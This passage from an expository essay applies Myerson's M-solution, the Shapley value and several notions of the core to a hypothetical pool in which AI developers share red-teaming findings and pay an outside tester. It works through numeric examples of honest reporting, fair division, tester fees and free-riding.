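For the half-admission terms, the weights that work are 0.3 for Developer 1 with low exposure, 0.7 for Developer 1 with high exposure, and 1 for Developer 2. The multiplier is 0.1 on the constraint against reporting low when exposure is high. It is zero on the constraint against the opposite lie, since a Developer 1 with low exposure would lose 15 by claiming high.

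These numbers come from two requirements. First, moving a contribution from one developer to the other shouldn't change the virtual total, since otherwise the programme would push contributions to one extreme. If the multiplier is α, this requires a weight of 0.2 + α for low exposure and 0.8 − α for high. The virtual value of admitting a Developer 1 with low exposure for free is then

[(0.2 + α) × 30 − α × 90] / 0.2 = 30 − 300α.

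Second, a lottery over admission can be optimal only if admitting the developer and turning it away are equally good, so the virtual value must be zero, which gives α = 0.1. Admission has a real value of 30 to this developer, but the higher payoff an impostor would get from it exactly offsets that value.

| Joint decision | Total virtual utility, low exposure | Total virtual utility, high exposure |
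|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0 | 0 |
| Developer 1 joins free | 0 | 90 |
| Developer 1 joins for 90 | 0 | 90 |

When exposure is high, the half-admission terms always admit Developer 1, which gives the maximum of 90. When exposure is low, all three decisions tie at zero, so a coin toss also achieves the maximum. The only positive multiplier is on a binding constraint. Both conditions hold, so the half-admission terms are incentive-efficient.

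The weighted totals confirm that the half-admission terms are efficient. No honest agreement between the two developers can exceed 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 90 = 72, and these terms reach 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 45 + 36 = 72. The other three agreements in the first table also reach 72, so they are efficient too. The linear programme can identify inefficient agreements, but it can't determine which of these four is fairest.

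An agreement reaches a weighted total of 72 only if Developer 1 always joins when its exposure is high and is then indifferent between honesty and lying. Salamanca notes that this honesty constraint binds in every incentive-efficient agreement between the two developers. Suppose the pool lowered the contribution for high exposure to 40 but still admitted Developer 1 half the time when it reported low exposure. With high exposure, Developer 1 would then get 5 more from honesty than from lying, and the weighted total would be only 71.5. The pool could raise the chance of admission for low exposure to 5/9 without tempting anyone to lie, which would increase the low type's payoff from 15 to 16.7 without making anyone worse off.

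This proof covers only agreements that the two developers can make by themselves. If the Tester can confirm reports at no cost, the confirmed-report terms leave Developer 1 just as well off and raise Developer 2's payoff from 36 to 39.

### Turning away an honest member

An efficient agreement can exclude a developer that has told the truth. The half-admission terms do this in 10% of cases and lose 30 each time, an average loss of 3 from the possible 78. The risk of exclusion is necessary because without it, a Developer 1 with high exposure would never contribute 45.

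The lottery also benefits a developer with low exposure, even though it sometimes excludes that developer. The pool could admit the developer 75% of the time if it charged 30 for admission. This would deter lies equally well and raise the expected total to 76.5. But the developer would then gain nothing, whereas a 50% chance of joining free is worth 15 to it. The risk of exclusion lets the pool offer free admission to a developer with low exposure without attracting one with high exposure.

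A more serious objection is that no real pool would run such a lottery. Once Developer 1 has reported low exposure and lost the coin toss, both developers would gain if Developer 2 let it in for 15. If Developer 1 expected that offer, lying when its exposure was high would be worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 75 = 82.5, compared with 45 for honesty. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) points out that players who foresee a reason to renegotiate may reject an agreement from the start. If the developers can't commit to exclusion and Developer 2 always gives in, only terms with a single price keep Developer 1 honest, and Developer 2 gets at most 30.

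Myerson recognised this problem in the 1984 paper, using the example of wage negotiations. A company that can afford only low wages may have to endure a strike to prove it, because a richer company would rather pay more than lose production. But the start of the strike reveals that the company is poor, and both sides would then prefer to settle at once. It is hard to see how they could commit to continuing the strike.

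A pool could replace the coin toss with a less arbitrary rule, such as giving a developer that reports low exposure only part of the tests and fixes. In the Nobel lecture, Myerson points out that the probability of a trade can also stand for an expected quantity. If half of the material is worth half as much to each type, partial access produces the same payoffs as the lottery. The earlier example of a seller who can sell only a third of its good stock works this way. The good stock is worth 40 a unit to the seller, but Myerson calculates a virtual value of 50, because a seller of bad goods would like to pass them off as good. The price is also 50, so selling more would bring no virtual gain, and the agreement is efficient even though two-thirds of the good stock goes unsold.

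Partial access can be better than the lottery if the pool chooses the material well. Suppose a basic package of tests for common weaknesses is worth 25 to a developer with low exposure and 45 to one with high exposure. The pool could give the package free to any developer that reports low exposure and still charge 45 for full access. The low type would gain 25 instead of 15, nobody else would lose, and the expected total would rise from 75 to 77. But a package that contained the fixes for the most severe weaknesses might be worth 20 to the low type and 70 to the high type. If the pool gave that package away, it could charge the high type no more than 20 for full access without encouraging it to lie. The pool should therefore keep whatever matters most to developers with high exposure out of the free package.

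Delay can work much the same way. If the benefits of joining accrue evenly over a year, a six-month wait halves them for both types. If serious weaknesses are more urgent, a shorter wait may be enough. For example, if joining after three months is still worth 25 to the low type but only 45 to the high type, the payoffs are the same as with the basic package.

Both substitutes are easier to defend in public than a coin toss, but neither removes the temptation to renegotiate. Developer 2 could still offer to sell the missing material or shorten the wait. A pool could make this harder by leaving admission to an outside administrator and having members forfeit a deposit if they make side deals. Developer 2 might also refuse such deals if it expected to negotiate with many other developers, since each concession would give the next developer more reason to understate its exposure.

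Excluding developers with low exposure may also be bad for the public, since a developer that expects few lawsuits or lost sales could still have a dangerous model. To protect the public, a pool could give every member the fixes for the most dangerous weaknesses and restrict access only to the other fixes, even if this meant collecting less from members with high exposure.

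## Dividing the gains among developers and an outside tester

Free entry and a price of 90 are both efficient, so efficiency alone doesn't determine how much Developer 1 should contribute. Myerson's M-solution chooses among efficient agreements by extending the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing gains when nobody has private information.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that each player should receive the average amount it adds to the group when players join one at a time in random order. Suppose developer A has fixes that B and C need. A and either partner gain 60 together, and all three gain 90, because A's engineers can't fully help both partners at once. Groups without A gain nothing. A adds nothing if it joins first, 60 if it joins second and 90 if it joins last. Each position is equally likely, so A's share is 50. B and C are interchangeable, so they split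 the remaining 40 and get 20 each.

In general, if v(S) is what coalition S can gain, player i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where s is the number of players in S and the sum runs over all coalitions that include i. With two players, each gets what it could have gained alone plus half of the extra gain from cooperating.

Shapley showed that this is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player that never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's shares in two unrelated games add up to its share in the two combined.

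The formula requires a single number for each coalition's total gain, but when members have private information, that total can depend on how they divide it. In the running example, the two developers' total gain ranges from 72 to 78 across the efficient agreements.

### Building the M-solution

Myerson deals with this by measuring gains in virtual utility, the payoff adjusted for the honesty constraints that bind. The M-solution takes five steps:

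1. Choose a weight for every type of every player and a multiplier for every incentive constraint. These determine the virtual utilities.
2. Find each coalition's *threat*, the mechanism it would commit to if the other players refused to cooperate. For each combination of types, the coalition's worth is its members' total virtual utility when it and the remaining players carry out their threats.
3. Calculate the Shapley value from these worths for each combination of types, then average each player's share over what it believes about the others.
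4. Convert the virtual shares into real payoffs, which Myerson calls *warranted claims*.
5. Check whether an incentive-compatible mechanism can give every type its claim. If none can, start again with other weights and multipliers.

The second and third steps assume that players can freely transfer virtual utility to one another, which gives each coalition a single worth for each combination of types. Real players can't do this, so the last step is to check that an actual agreement produces the result. Myerson writes that it took him eight years to see that he should use virtual utility here.

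If ωᵢ(tᵢ) is the claim of type tᵢ and φ̄ᵢ(tᵢ) is its average Shapley share in virtual utility, the fourth step solves

[λᵢ(tᵢ) + Σ αᵢ(rᵢ | tᵢ)] ωᵢ(tᵢ) − Σ αᵢ(tᵢ | sᵢ) ωᵢ(sᵢ) = p(tᵢ) φ̄ᵢ(tᵢ).

The two sums run over the same types as in the formula for virtual utility.

### Why half of 90 is Developer 1's fair contribution

Suppose first that there is no Tester. We start with a multiplier of zero on the constraint that stops a high-exposure Developer 1 from reporting low exposure, so virtual utility equals real utility. The developers split the gain of 30 or 90 equally because neither gains anything alone. Developer 1 can claim 15 or 45, depending on its type, and Developer 2 can claim 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 45 = 39.

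No honest agreement between the two developers can meet all these claims. If Developer 1 gets 15 and 45, Developer 2 can get at most 36. Raising the multiplier to 0.05 lowers the virtual value of admitting a low-exposure Developer 1 from 30 to 15. Developer 1's claims stay the same, but Developer 2's falls to 37.5, which is still more than 36.

At 0.1, the multiplier that showed the half-admission terms to be efficient, both developers' virtual shares are zero when exposure is low. When exposure is high, each gets half of 90. Developer 2 can therefore claim 0.8 × 45 = 36. The low type's real claim ω follows from

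0.3ω − 0.1 × 45 = 0.2 × 0,

which gives 15. The half-admission terms deliver exactly 15, 45 and 36, so they are the M-solution for the two developers. With a multiplier above 0.1, the low type could claim more than 15 while the other claims stayed the same, and no honest agreement could meet them all.

The low type's virtual share is zero only because the 45 that an impostor could get counts against its own 15.

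### The axioms behind the two-player solution

The three axioms in Myerson's bargaining paper also support this division for two players. Probability invariance means that only probabilities multiplied by payoffs matter. The extension axiom is a version of the principle that removing irrelevant options shouldn't change the outcome. The random-dictatorship axiom covers cases where each player has an obvious best contract to impose on the other. If tossing a coin for the right to impose a contract is efficient, the solution should include that coin toss.

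In the running example, Developer 1 would choose to join free, which gives it 30 if its exposure is low and 90 if its exposure is high. Developer 2 would charge 90, which gives it 72 on average. A coin toss between these contracts gives Developer 1's two types 15 and 45 and Developer 2 an average of 36, as before. The half-admission terms are this coin toss. On heads, Developer 1 joins free. On tails, it pays 90 if its exposure is high and stays out if its exposure is low.

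Salamanca notes that the M-solution and the axiomatic solution agree in every two-player bargaining problem where each side's only option if talks fail is to walk away. With three or more players, no axioms support the M-solution. Myerson justifies it there as a rule that unifies the Shapley value, Nash's bargaining solution and his own two-player solution. He also treats generality as evidence for a rule, so if two rules seem equally plausible in simple games, he prefers the one that extends naturally to harder games.

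Myerson proved that every game of this kind has at least one M-solution, provided the players have finitely many types and decisions. He also proved that in an M-solution each type gets at least what it could secure on its own, even if the other players tried to minimize its payoff. The M-solution therefore meets the participation constraint when the outside option is acting alone. A game may have several M-solutions, though Myerson conjectured that there are usually only finitely many.

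### What a coalition can threaten

When coalitions are orthogonal, as in the running example, a coalition's best threat is the one that maximises its members' expected virtual total. If the coalition can also hurt outsiders, its threat in the M-solution maximises the expected difference between its own total and theirs. Myerson calls these *rational threats*.

For example, suppose developers A and B would together gain 60 by cooperating, and neither has private information. If talks fail, A could publish B's weaknesses, which would reduce A's payoff by 5 and B's by 20. Because B would lose 15 more than A, the threat raises A's share to (60 + 15)/2 = 37.5 and leaves B with 22.5. Without the threat, each would get 30. A pool could avoid rewarding such threats by having developers sign a confidentiality agreement before they negotiate.

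Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, offer another way to value threats that also accounts for players' ability to share information selectively. It is based on axioms, including versions of the properties that single out the Shapley value. But for two players it coincides with an earlier solution by Adam and Ehud Kalai, which Salamanca points out does not account for the need for honest reporting. In the running example, it would give each developer 39 on average. Without a Tester, the developers could achieve that only by agreeing on a price of 39 before any red-teaming, since a Developer 1 that knew its exposure was low would refuse that price.

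Myerson requires only the agreement that includes everyone to give its members a reason to report truthfully. A smaller coalition's threat doesn't have to do this, or divide the gain fairly among its members. He argues that coalitions commit to their threats, and collect reports from their members, before anyone knows which coalition will form. If the players are nearly certain that everyone will join, they can judge a threat by what it contributes to the overall plan. The relaxed requirement also makes it easier to prove that a solution exists, because when coalitions can affect one another, the set of threats that give one coalition's members a reason to report truthfully may change abruptly with what another coalition does.

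### Adding the Tester

Once the Tester can confirm Developer 1's report, the need to keep Developer 1 honest no longer limits how the players divide the 78, and the multiplier is zero. The confirmed-report terms give 15 and 45 to Developer 1's two types, 39 to Developer 2 and nothing to the Tester. De Clippel shows that these are the only M-solution payoffs.

Developer 2 gets 3 more than under the half-admission terms, entirely because of the Tester. The M-solution does not reflect this because it uses the same multipliers for every coalition. With a multiplier of zero, the two developers on their own are worth 30 if exposure is low and 90 if it is high, as though they could ignore the honesty constraint without the Tester's help. By that calculation, the Tester never adds anything, so its Shapley value is zero.

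De Clippel compares this with a procedure in which the three players are put in random order after Developer 1 learns its type. The first player proposes a contract for all three. If the second rejects it, the first drops out and the second proposes a contract to the third. If the third rejects any proposal, nobody cooperates.

| Who proposes | Chance | Developer 1, low exposure | Developer 1, high exposure | Developer 2 | Tester |
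|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 first | 1/3 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer 2 first | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 0 |
| Tester first, then Developer 1 | 1/6 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Tester first, then Developer 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 6 |
| Average | | 15 | 45 | 38 | 1 |

The Tester gains only when it proposes first and Developer 2 comes second. Developer 2 could reject the proposal and demand 90 from Developer 1, for an expected payoff of 72. The Tester therefore has to offer 72 to Developer 2, but can keep the remaining 6 of the 78. On average, it is as if Developer 2 paid the Tester a fee of 1. De Clippel finds this reasonable because only Developer 2 needs the Tester's help to collect the full gain.

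Salamanca reaches a similar answer by requiring smaller coalitions' threats to be both honest and fair to their members. Without the Tester, the two developers could split the gain of 90 equally when exposure is high. To keep a high-exposure Developer 1 from claiming low exposure, they could admit a low-exposure Developer 1 only 60% of the time, for a contribution of 15. Each developer would then gain 9 on average when exposure is low. With the Tester, the total gain could be 30 instead of 18. The three players split the extra 12 equally, so each developer gets 13 and the Tester gets 4. Low exposure occurs 20% of the time, so the Tester's average payoff is 0.8.

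| Agreement | Developer 1, low exposure | Developer 1, high exposure | Developer 2 | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-solution without the Tester | 15 | 45 | 36 | – |
| M-solution with the Tester | 15 | 45 | 39 | 0 |
| Random order | 15 | 45 | 38 | 1 |
| Honest and fair threats | 13 | 45 | 38.6 | 0.8 |

Salamanca concedes a weakness in the last row, where a low-exposure Developer 1 helps pay the Tester even though only Developer 2 needs the Tester to collect the full gain.

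De Clippel doesn't regard his example as a criticism of Myerson. He modelled it on Guillermo Owen's 1972 banker game, in which two players create a gain but can't easily share it, and a banker helps them transfer it. An earlier extension of the Shapley value gives the banker nothing. That result led to new research on what fairness requires in such games, and de Clippel hoped his example would do the same for games with private information.

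There is a good case for paying the Tester something in a real pool. Two developers may well sign a contract without an outside tester, and they would then need terms that keep Developer 1 honest. Because they could do this so easily, Myerson's assumption that everyone is almost certain to join is hard to defend.

### Paying for outside tests

The M-solution would still cover the cost of the checks. Suppose each check costs the Tester 20. In one M-solution, if Developer 1 reports low exposure, it joins free half the time. The other half, the Tester checks the report and Developer 2 gets the gain. If Developer 1 is honest, the Tester runs a check in 10% of cases, at an average cost of 2. Repeating the five steps leaves Developer 1's payoffs unchanged and gives Developer 2 a payoff of 37, with the other 2 reimbursing the Tester. The Tester makes no profit unless the rule for dividing the gains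 changes.

Overheads are a bigger problem, because a tester needs skilled staff and secure equipment even when it has nothing to check. If it has already paid for them when negotiations start, their cost doesn't affect the division. Suppose free checks would raise Developer 2's payoff by 3, but setting up the Tester costs 2 per pool. The Tester would be worth having, but the random-order payment of 1 wouldn't recover its costs. A commercial tester should therefore negotiate its contract before it invests, while it can still refuse and the participation constraint requires its payment to cover the whole cost. A government could also fund the Tester, and then the members wouldn't need to give it a share.

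The fair payment would be larger if low exposure were more common. If both types were equally likely, the Tester would raise Developer 2's payoff from 22.5 to 30. The Tester would receive an average of 2.5 under the random-order procedure and still nothing under the M-solution. For both sets of odds, the random-order payment is a third of what Developer 2 would otherwise gain from having the Tester. A pool could start fee negotiations at that amount, although it may differ from the highest fee that no subgroup would undercut.

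The form of the payment also affects a tester's incentives. In de Clippel's example, the Tester can collect its average of 6 by taking the whole gain of 30 whenever exposure is low. The model assumes that the Tester always reports the truth, but a real tester paid this way would profit from overlooking serious weaknesses. A fixed fee of 6 would have the same average value without creating that incentive.

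### When an informed member gets too much

The M-solution can also be too generous to a player with private information. Salamanca gives an example that carries over easily to a pool. Suppose any two of three developers, A, B and C, can commission a joint test for 10, and the one left out gets nothing from it. The test is worth 10 each to A and B. It is worth 10 to C with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, and only C knows which.

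If A and B work together, each can gain 5 for certain. In a deal with C where a coin toss decides who sets the terms, A would gain only 4.75 on average, or 4.5 if the terms also had to keep C honest. C therefore seems to have the weakest bargaining position, but the M-solution still gives all three a third of what the test is worth to them, as though the doubt about C didn't matter. A and B get 3.33 each, and C gets 3.33 if it values the test at 10 and 1.67 if it values it at 5.

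This happens because the weight on C's low type is 0.2, twice its probability. The low type's gain of 5 therefore counts as 10 in virtual utility, and every pair appears to be worth 10 whichever type C is. The M-solution also leaves out how a pair would divide its gain. For instance, A and C can threaten to commission the test entirely at A's expense, although A would have no reason to agree.

Salamanca's alternative, the *S-solution*, requires each coalition's threat to share the virtual gain fairly among its members. A stricter version also requires the threats to be honest, as in the calculation that gave the Tester 0.8.

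| Rule | A and B, each | C, if the test is worth 10 | C, if the test is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-solution | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| S-solution | 3.39 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| S-solution with honest threats | 3.42 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

Under the S-solution, only C's low type gets less than it does under the M-solution. If C values the test at 10, it still gets 3.33, so the S-solution corrects for only part of C's apparent weakness. Salamanca admits that readers may disagree about what C deserves and recommends keeping both solutions because each captures different features of the example.

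The S-solution may also not exist, which is a serious drawback. Salamanca demonstrates this with a four-player game in which nobody has private information. Three of the players can choose to give players 1 and 2 a gain of 2 each, give players 2 and 3 a gain of 1 each, or toss a coin between the two. With equal weights, fairness would require player 1 to get 1 more than player 3, and player 2 to get 1 more than player 1. The second condition holds only if they always choose the gains for players 2 and 3, but then player 3 gets more than player 1. There is no solution with unequal weights either.

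The choice between the two solutions matters less when the pool's members can pay each other in money. In the paper on side payments, Salamanca proves that the M-solution and the S-solution then give the same payoffs, as long as coalitions are orthogonal and threats need not be honest. The extra requirement has no effect because money lets the members of every coalition divide its gain fairly.

Contributing in kind instead of in money can greatly change how the gains are divided, as another of Salamanca's examples shows. Any two of three developers can together gain 100 with probability 0.8 or 80 with probability 0.2. The first two can split the gain equally, but a deal between either of them and the third developer gives the third nearly everything, perhaps because the work only suits its own models. In one version, the partner gets 10 of the 100 or 4 of the 80. The M-solution still gives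 each developer 32 on average, while the S-solution gives the third about 5.9 and the others about 45.1 each. If the third developer could pay its partners in money, it would be as good a partner as the others, and both solutions would give it 32.

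## Checking whether some members would leave and pool on their own

A fair division of the gains doesn't guarantee that everyone will stay. For simplicity, suppose the three developers who can commission a joint test in pairs all know that the test is worth 10 to each of them. The M-solution gives each developer 3.33. But A and B could leave C out and gain 5 each, so they have little reason to accept 3.33.

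The *core* contains only agreements that no coalition would want to leave in this way. When nobody has private information and members can pay each other, an agreement that gives each player i a payoff xᵢ is in the core if

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S)

for every coalition S, where the sum runs over the members of S and v(S) is what they can gain by themselves. In the example, every pair must get at least 10. Adding up the conditions for the three pairs counts each developer twice, so the total would have to be at least 15, but it is only 10. The core is empty, and some pair will want to leave whatever the division. If all three could share the test and gain 18 together, shares of 6 each would be in the core, because every pair would get 12.

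### What members of a breakaway group can believe

With private information, there is no single v(S), and Wilson's two cores make opposite assumptions about what a coalition's members tell each other. Suppose the pool has agreed on x. A coalition has an objection if it can find an agreement y of its own, and an event E (a set of possible combinations of types), such that

Uᵢ(y | tᵢ, E) > Uᵢ(x | tᵢ, E)

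for every member i and every type tᵢ that is possible under E. In words, every member prefers y, given its own findings and the belief that E has occurred. For the *coarse core*, E must already be common knowledge among the coalition's members. For the *fine core*, members can tell each other anything and are believed, so E can be as narrow as a single combination of types.

The half-admission terms are in the coarse core but not the fine core. When exposure is low, these terms give Developer 1 an average of 15 and Developer 2 nothing. The developers could instead agree that Developer 1 joins for a contribution of 10, which would give them 20 and 10. This objection is valid under the fine core, which contains only agreements with a single price of 30 or less. It isn't valid under the coarse core, because Developer 2 doesn't know that exposure is low.

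The coarse core seems more sensible here. A Developer 1 with high exposure would gain 80 instead of 45 from the same deal, so Developer 2 shouldn't believe a claim of low exposure. In other cases, a member can make a claim that others have good reason to believe. *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* (Dutta and Vohra, 2003) gives an auction example that also applies to a tester with one free slot this month. Developer A values the slot at 10 or 5 and Developer B values it at 6 or 1, with all combinations equally likely. Under the pool's rules, A gets the slot whenever its value is 10. If B's value is 6, A pays 6 and the tester passes 1 of that to B. If B's value is 1, A pays 5. A then gains 4.5 on average and the tester keeps 5.

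But A could offer the tester 5.1 to leave B out. A would gain 4.9 and the tester 5.1, so both would do better. The tester can conclude that A values the slot at 10, because an A that valued it at 5 would lose by offering that much. The coarse core does not take the offer into account, because the tester didn't know A's value beforehand.

Dutta and Vohra therefore propose the *credible core*. An objection counts only if the types it is meant for would gain from the new agreement and report honestly under it, and no other type would gain by posing as one of them. The half-admission terms are in this core. When a group has only one informed and one uninformed member, and they can pay each other money, the credible and coarse cores are the same, because the two could have written any believable side deal into their original agreement.

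### When no honest agreement keeps everyone in

The coarse core allows the fewest objections of these cores, so it is the least likely to be empty. *Incomplete information, incentive compatibility, and the core* (Vohra, 1999) added incentive constraints to Wilson's model and showed that even the coarse core can then be empty. Forges and colleagues later found an example in which it is empty even when members can use lotteries and pay each other.

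In a version for AI developers, Developer 1 owns an archive of attacks, Developer 2 owns two units of one kind of fix, and Developer 3 owns two units of another kind. Developer 1 has two equally likely types. The first type values its archive at 20 and any two units of fixes at the same amount. Its archive is worth 30 to either partner, so this type should trade it. The second type values its archive at 10, but that archive is worth nothing to the partners, so this type should keep it. The second type also values the first unit of each kind of fix at 8 and has no use for a second unit of the same kind.

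If Developer 1 deals with only one partner, the first type swaps its archive for two units of the same fix. The second type has no reason to pose as the first, because it would be giving up something worth 10 for fixes worth 8. When all three cooperate, the partners want to keep equal amounts of the two kinds of fix, so the first type might get one unit of each. That package is worth 16 to the second type, which would now gain by posing as the first. Honest reports would give the two types a total of 20 + 10 = 30, and dishonest reports 20 + 16 = 36. By the test described earlier, no payments can make honesty worthwhile. The same is true of every other efficient exchange.

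Any pair can secure a combined payoff of 40 on average. Keeping every pair in the full group would therefore take a total of 60. The three developers could achieve that if everyone were honest, but with the incentive constraints they can achieve at most 57. The full group falls short because it offers a more varied package, which appeals more to the type it isn't meant for.

Vohra also identified cases in which the core is not empty, including when the group has two members, when members' payoffs are linear in what they receive, and when the other members can together work out what any one member knows. The last case gives developers a reason to test each other's models, because a lie by one developer would then contradict what the others had found.

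### Votes, mediators and severance payments

Serrano and Vohra test whether a coalition would leave with the same unanimous vote that tests whether a rule is durable, except that only the coalition's members vote. They prove that an agreement survives every such vote if and only if it is in the credible core.

A mediator makes more departures possible. In another of their examples, with payoffs multiplied by 100, two members are each equally likely to be ordinary or special. The pool gives an ordinary member 105 if the other is ordinary and 80 if the other is special. It gives a special member 109 if the other is ordinary and 500 if both are special. The mediator collects the members' reports and proposes leaving unless both are special. Outside the pool, an ordinary member would get 100 or 89.5 in the same two cases, which raises its average from 92.5 to 94.75. A special member would get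 109.45 rather than 109 when the other is ordinary, and would still get 500 when both are special. Members who decide independently can't arrange to leave in every case except when both are special, and without the mediator no believable departure would work.

Myerson (2007), in *Virtual utility and the core for games with incomplete information*, also lets the mediator choose at random which coalition to invite. He still proves that the core is not empty if types are independent, members can make side payments and the game is balanced. Balanced roughly means that the whole pool can match whatever members could achieve by dividing their time among smaller groups. The archive example fails this condition because three pairs that each cooperated half the time would produce 60, while the whole group can produce at most 57. The result also assumes that payments need to balance only on average,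 so a pool would need a reserve fund. Independence is doubtful for developers that train their models by similar methods.

Myerson finds that the pool may also need to offer *severance payments* to members who leave, because such a payment can undermine a private deal by attracting a type the deal was not meant for. Suppose developer A is equally likely to have high or low exposure, and B has fixes worth 100 to A if its exposure is high and 50 if it is low. The pool gives A 55 when its exposure is high and 10 when it is low. It gives B 40 and 50 in those two cases, an average of 45.

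A could offer B 43 for a private deal. With high exposure, A would gain 57, and B would get 43 instead of 40. With low exposure, A would gain only 7 and would prefer to stay in the pool, so B can infer from the offer that A's exposure is high. If the pool promises A a severance payment of 5 for leaving after it reports low exposure, the private deal would be worth 12 to A with low exposure, and A would make the same offer in both cases. B could then no longer infer A's exposure and would refuse, because 43 is less than the 45 it expects from the pool. With high exposure, A would do better in the pool than by offering B more than 45. The pool never has to make the payment, since nobody leaves.

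Who proposes a deal can also matter. In *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability* (Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano, 2022), a proposal may reveal something about its sender, or its terms may attract only certain types of recipient. Without the severance payment, B could offer A the fixes for 43, and only a high-exposure A would accept. But Kamishiro and colleagues also find that inefficient agreements can survive, because members may suspect the motives behind any proposed replacement.

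### The most the Tester can charge

The core also limits what the Tester can charge in the running example. The Tester's checks raise Developer 2's payoff from 36 to 39, while Developer 1 still gets 15 or 45. If the Tester charged Developer 2 more than 3 on average, the two developers would do better by going back to something like the half-admission terms.

A fixed fee of 3 would still leave room for a side deal. When exposure is high, Developer 2 would keep 42 of the 45 that Developer 1 contributes. Developer 1 could offer Developer 2 a payment of 43 to leave the Tester out, and both would gain at least 1. Developer 2 could believe that exposure was high, because a Developer 1 with low exposure would never pay 43 for something worth 30. The developers could undercut any fee charged on high reports in this way.

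The pool should therefore charge the fee only when Developer 1 reports low exposure. It can take up to 15 each time, which is Developer 2's whole share in that case, for an average of up to 0.2 × 15 = 3. The developers can't undercut this fee. If they offered a low-exposure Developer 1 more than 15 without a check, they would have to admit it less than half the time to avoid attracting a high-exposure Developer 1. Developer 2 would then have to pay the low-exposure Developer 1 to join.

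These limits depend on which core the designer uses. Under the coarse core, the Tester could collect its 3 in any way, because the developers could not act on what a side offer revealed. Under the fine core, it could not charge anything, because the developers would believe each other without a check. The credible core seems the most realistic of the three for companies whose lawyers will ask why the other side is making an offer.

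The most the Tester can charge depends on how much more Developer 1's high type receives than its low type. If that difference is between 0 and 60, the limit is 6 minus a tenth of the difference. The Tester could therefore charge up to 6 if Developer 2 took all the remaining gain, but nothing under the single-price terms, which already keep Developer 1 honest without a check. The limit also has to cover the Tester's costs. If checks cost 2 on average, a limit of 3 leaves the Tester a profit of at most 1.

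If the Tester is paid from charges on low reports alone, it would again profit from overlooking serious weaknesses. A reserve fund can solve this by collecting 15 from Developer 2 after each low report and paying the Tester a fixed 3 per report, high or low. The Tester's pay then doesn't depend on the result, and the developers still have no charge on high reports to avoid.

Side deals may be less of a threat among members that expect to deal with each other for years. Ali and Liu (2019) show that if everyone can see what everyone else does, the prospect of retaliation can sustain agreements that a coalition would otherwise abandon. But if members can pay each other secretly, only agreements in the ordinary core may survive. A pool should therefore require members to disclose any payments they make to each other.

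### When a departure affects everyone else

So far, the coalitions have been orthogonal, so a coalition that leaves has not had to consider what the others do, and the others have not tried to stop it. In the joint-test example, though, if A and B plan to leave with 5 each, C could offer A 6 and keep 4. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, points out that outsiders sometimes have good reason to prevent a departure. A bargaining procedure meant to produce exactly the core must either restrict what outsiders can do or ensure that the departure doesn't harm them.

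Among competing developers, a departure often harms the others. Suppose three developers can gain 50 together, while any two could gain 40 by pooling without the third and taking customers worth 15 from it. A departure would cut the three developers' total gain from 50 to 25. But each pair would need at least 40 to stay, which requires a total of 60, so no division of the 50 prevents a departure. Once two developers have formed a pool, the third would accept terms that left it 14 worse off than if there were no pool at all, because it would lose 15 by staying out. The participation constraint therefore gives it little protection.

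Leaks can make a larger pool worse overall. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking the shared findings, and a leak would cost each of six developers 100, whether or not they belong to the pool. Going from five members to six raises the chance of a leak from 9.6% to 11.4%. This adds an expected cost of about 1.8 for the new member and about 9 in total for the other five. The sixth developer would want to join if its benefit from joining were 2, even though the group as a whole would lose.

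A coalition thinking of leaving must then predict how everyone else will respond. *Core-stable bidding rings* (Biran and Forges, 2009) solves part of this problem for bidders who collude in auctions. It assumes that members commit to their group before learning their types, that types are independent, and that each player's payoff depends on everyone's actions but only on its own type. Each group then chooses its best response to the other groups. Under these assumptions, balanced payments like those of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet make honesty worthwhile inside every group. A designer can therefore treat each group as if its members shared what they knew.

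This result about honesty still holds when outsiders' actions affect the group, but the group may not be stable. Biran and Forges call a group stable if no part of it would gain by leaving, assuming that the remaining members then regroup in the way that is worst for those who left. In ordinary auctions, where losers don't care who wins, a group of all bidders is stable. If bidders suffer when a competitor wins, a group of all bidders is still stable under some conditions, but a group of two out of three may not be. If a competitor's win can also help a bidder, even a group of all bidders can be unstable.

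A pool of red-teaming findings violates these assumptions whenever developers' models share weaknesses, because one developer's findings then affect what an agreement is worth to another. Stability may still be possible in some such cases. *Core-stable Rings in Second Price Auctions with Common Values* (Forges and Orzach, 2010) shows that all groups are stable in one kind of auction where the item is worth the same to every bidder but bidders have different information about its value. There is no general result, and Forges and Serrano explain that one is hard to obtain because the incentives inside a group depend on its threats against outsiders, and which threats are credible depends on what its members know.

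Myerson's guarantees for the M-solution still hold in such games, but Forges and Serrano think his account of coalitions' threats is convincing only when coalitions are orthogonal. The limit on the Tester's fee also depends on orthogonality.

### Staying out and benefiting anyway

An accident at one developer could bring regulation on all of them, so each benefits from the others' testing whether or not it belongs to the pool. Suppose there are three developers. Thorough testing costs a developer 12 and is worth 10 to each of the three, because it makes such an accident less likely. Pool members must test, and outsiders don't.

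| Developers in the pool | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | – | 54 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 36 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 | 18 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A member of the full pool can raise its payoff from 18 to 20 by leaving if the other two keep pooling. They would, since each gets 8 from testing and would get nothing if the pool collapsed. The likely outcome is that two developers pool and the third benefits without contributing. Dividing the total differently doesn't help, because each of the three would need 20 to stay, or 60 in total, and the full pool produces only 54.

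Under the cautious assumption of Biran and Forges, the full pool would count as stable. A developer that left would expect the other two to split up, and neither would then test, because testing alone costs 12 and returns only 10. But each of them would lose 8 by splitting up, so the developer that left has little reason to expect this. A designer who relies on this assumption could therefore approve a pool that one member will soon leave.

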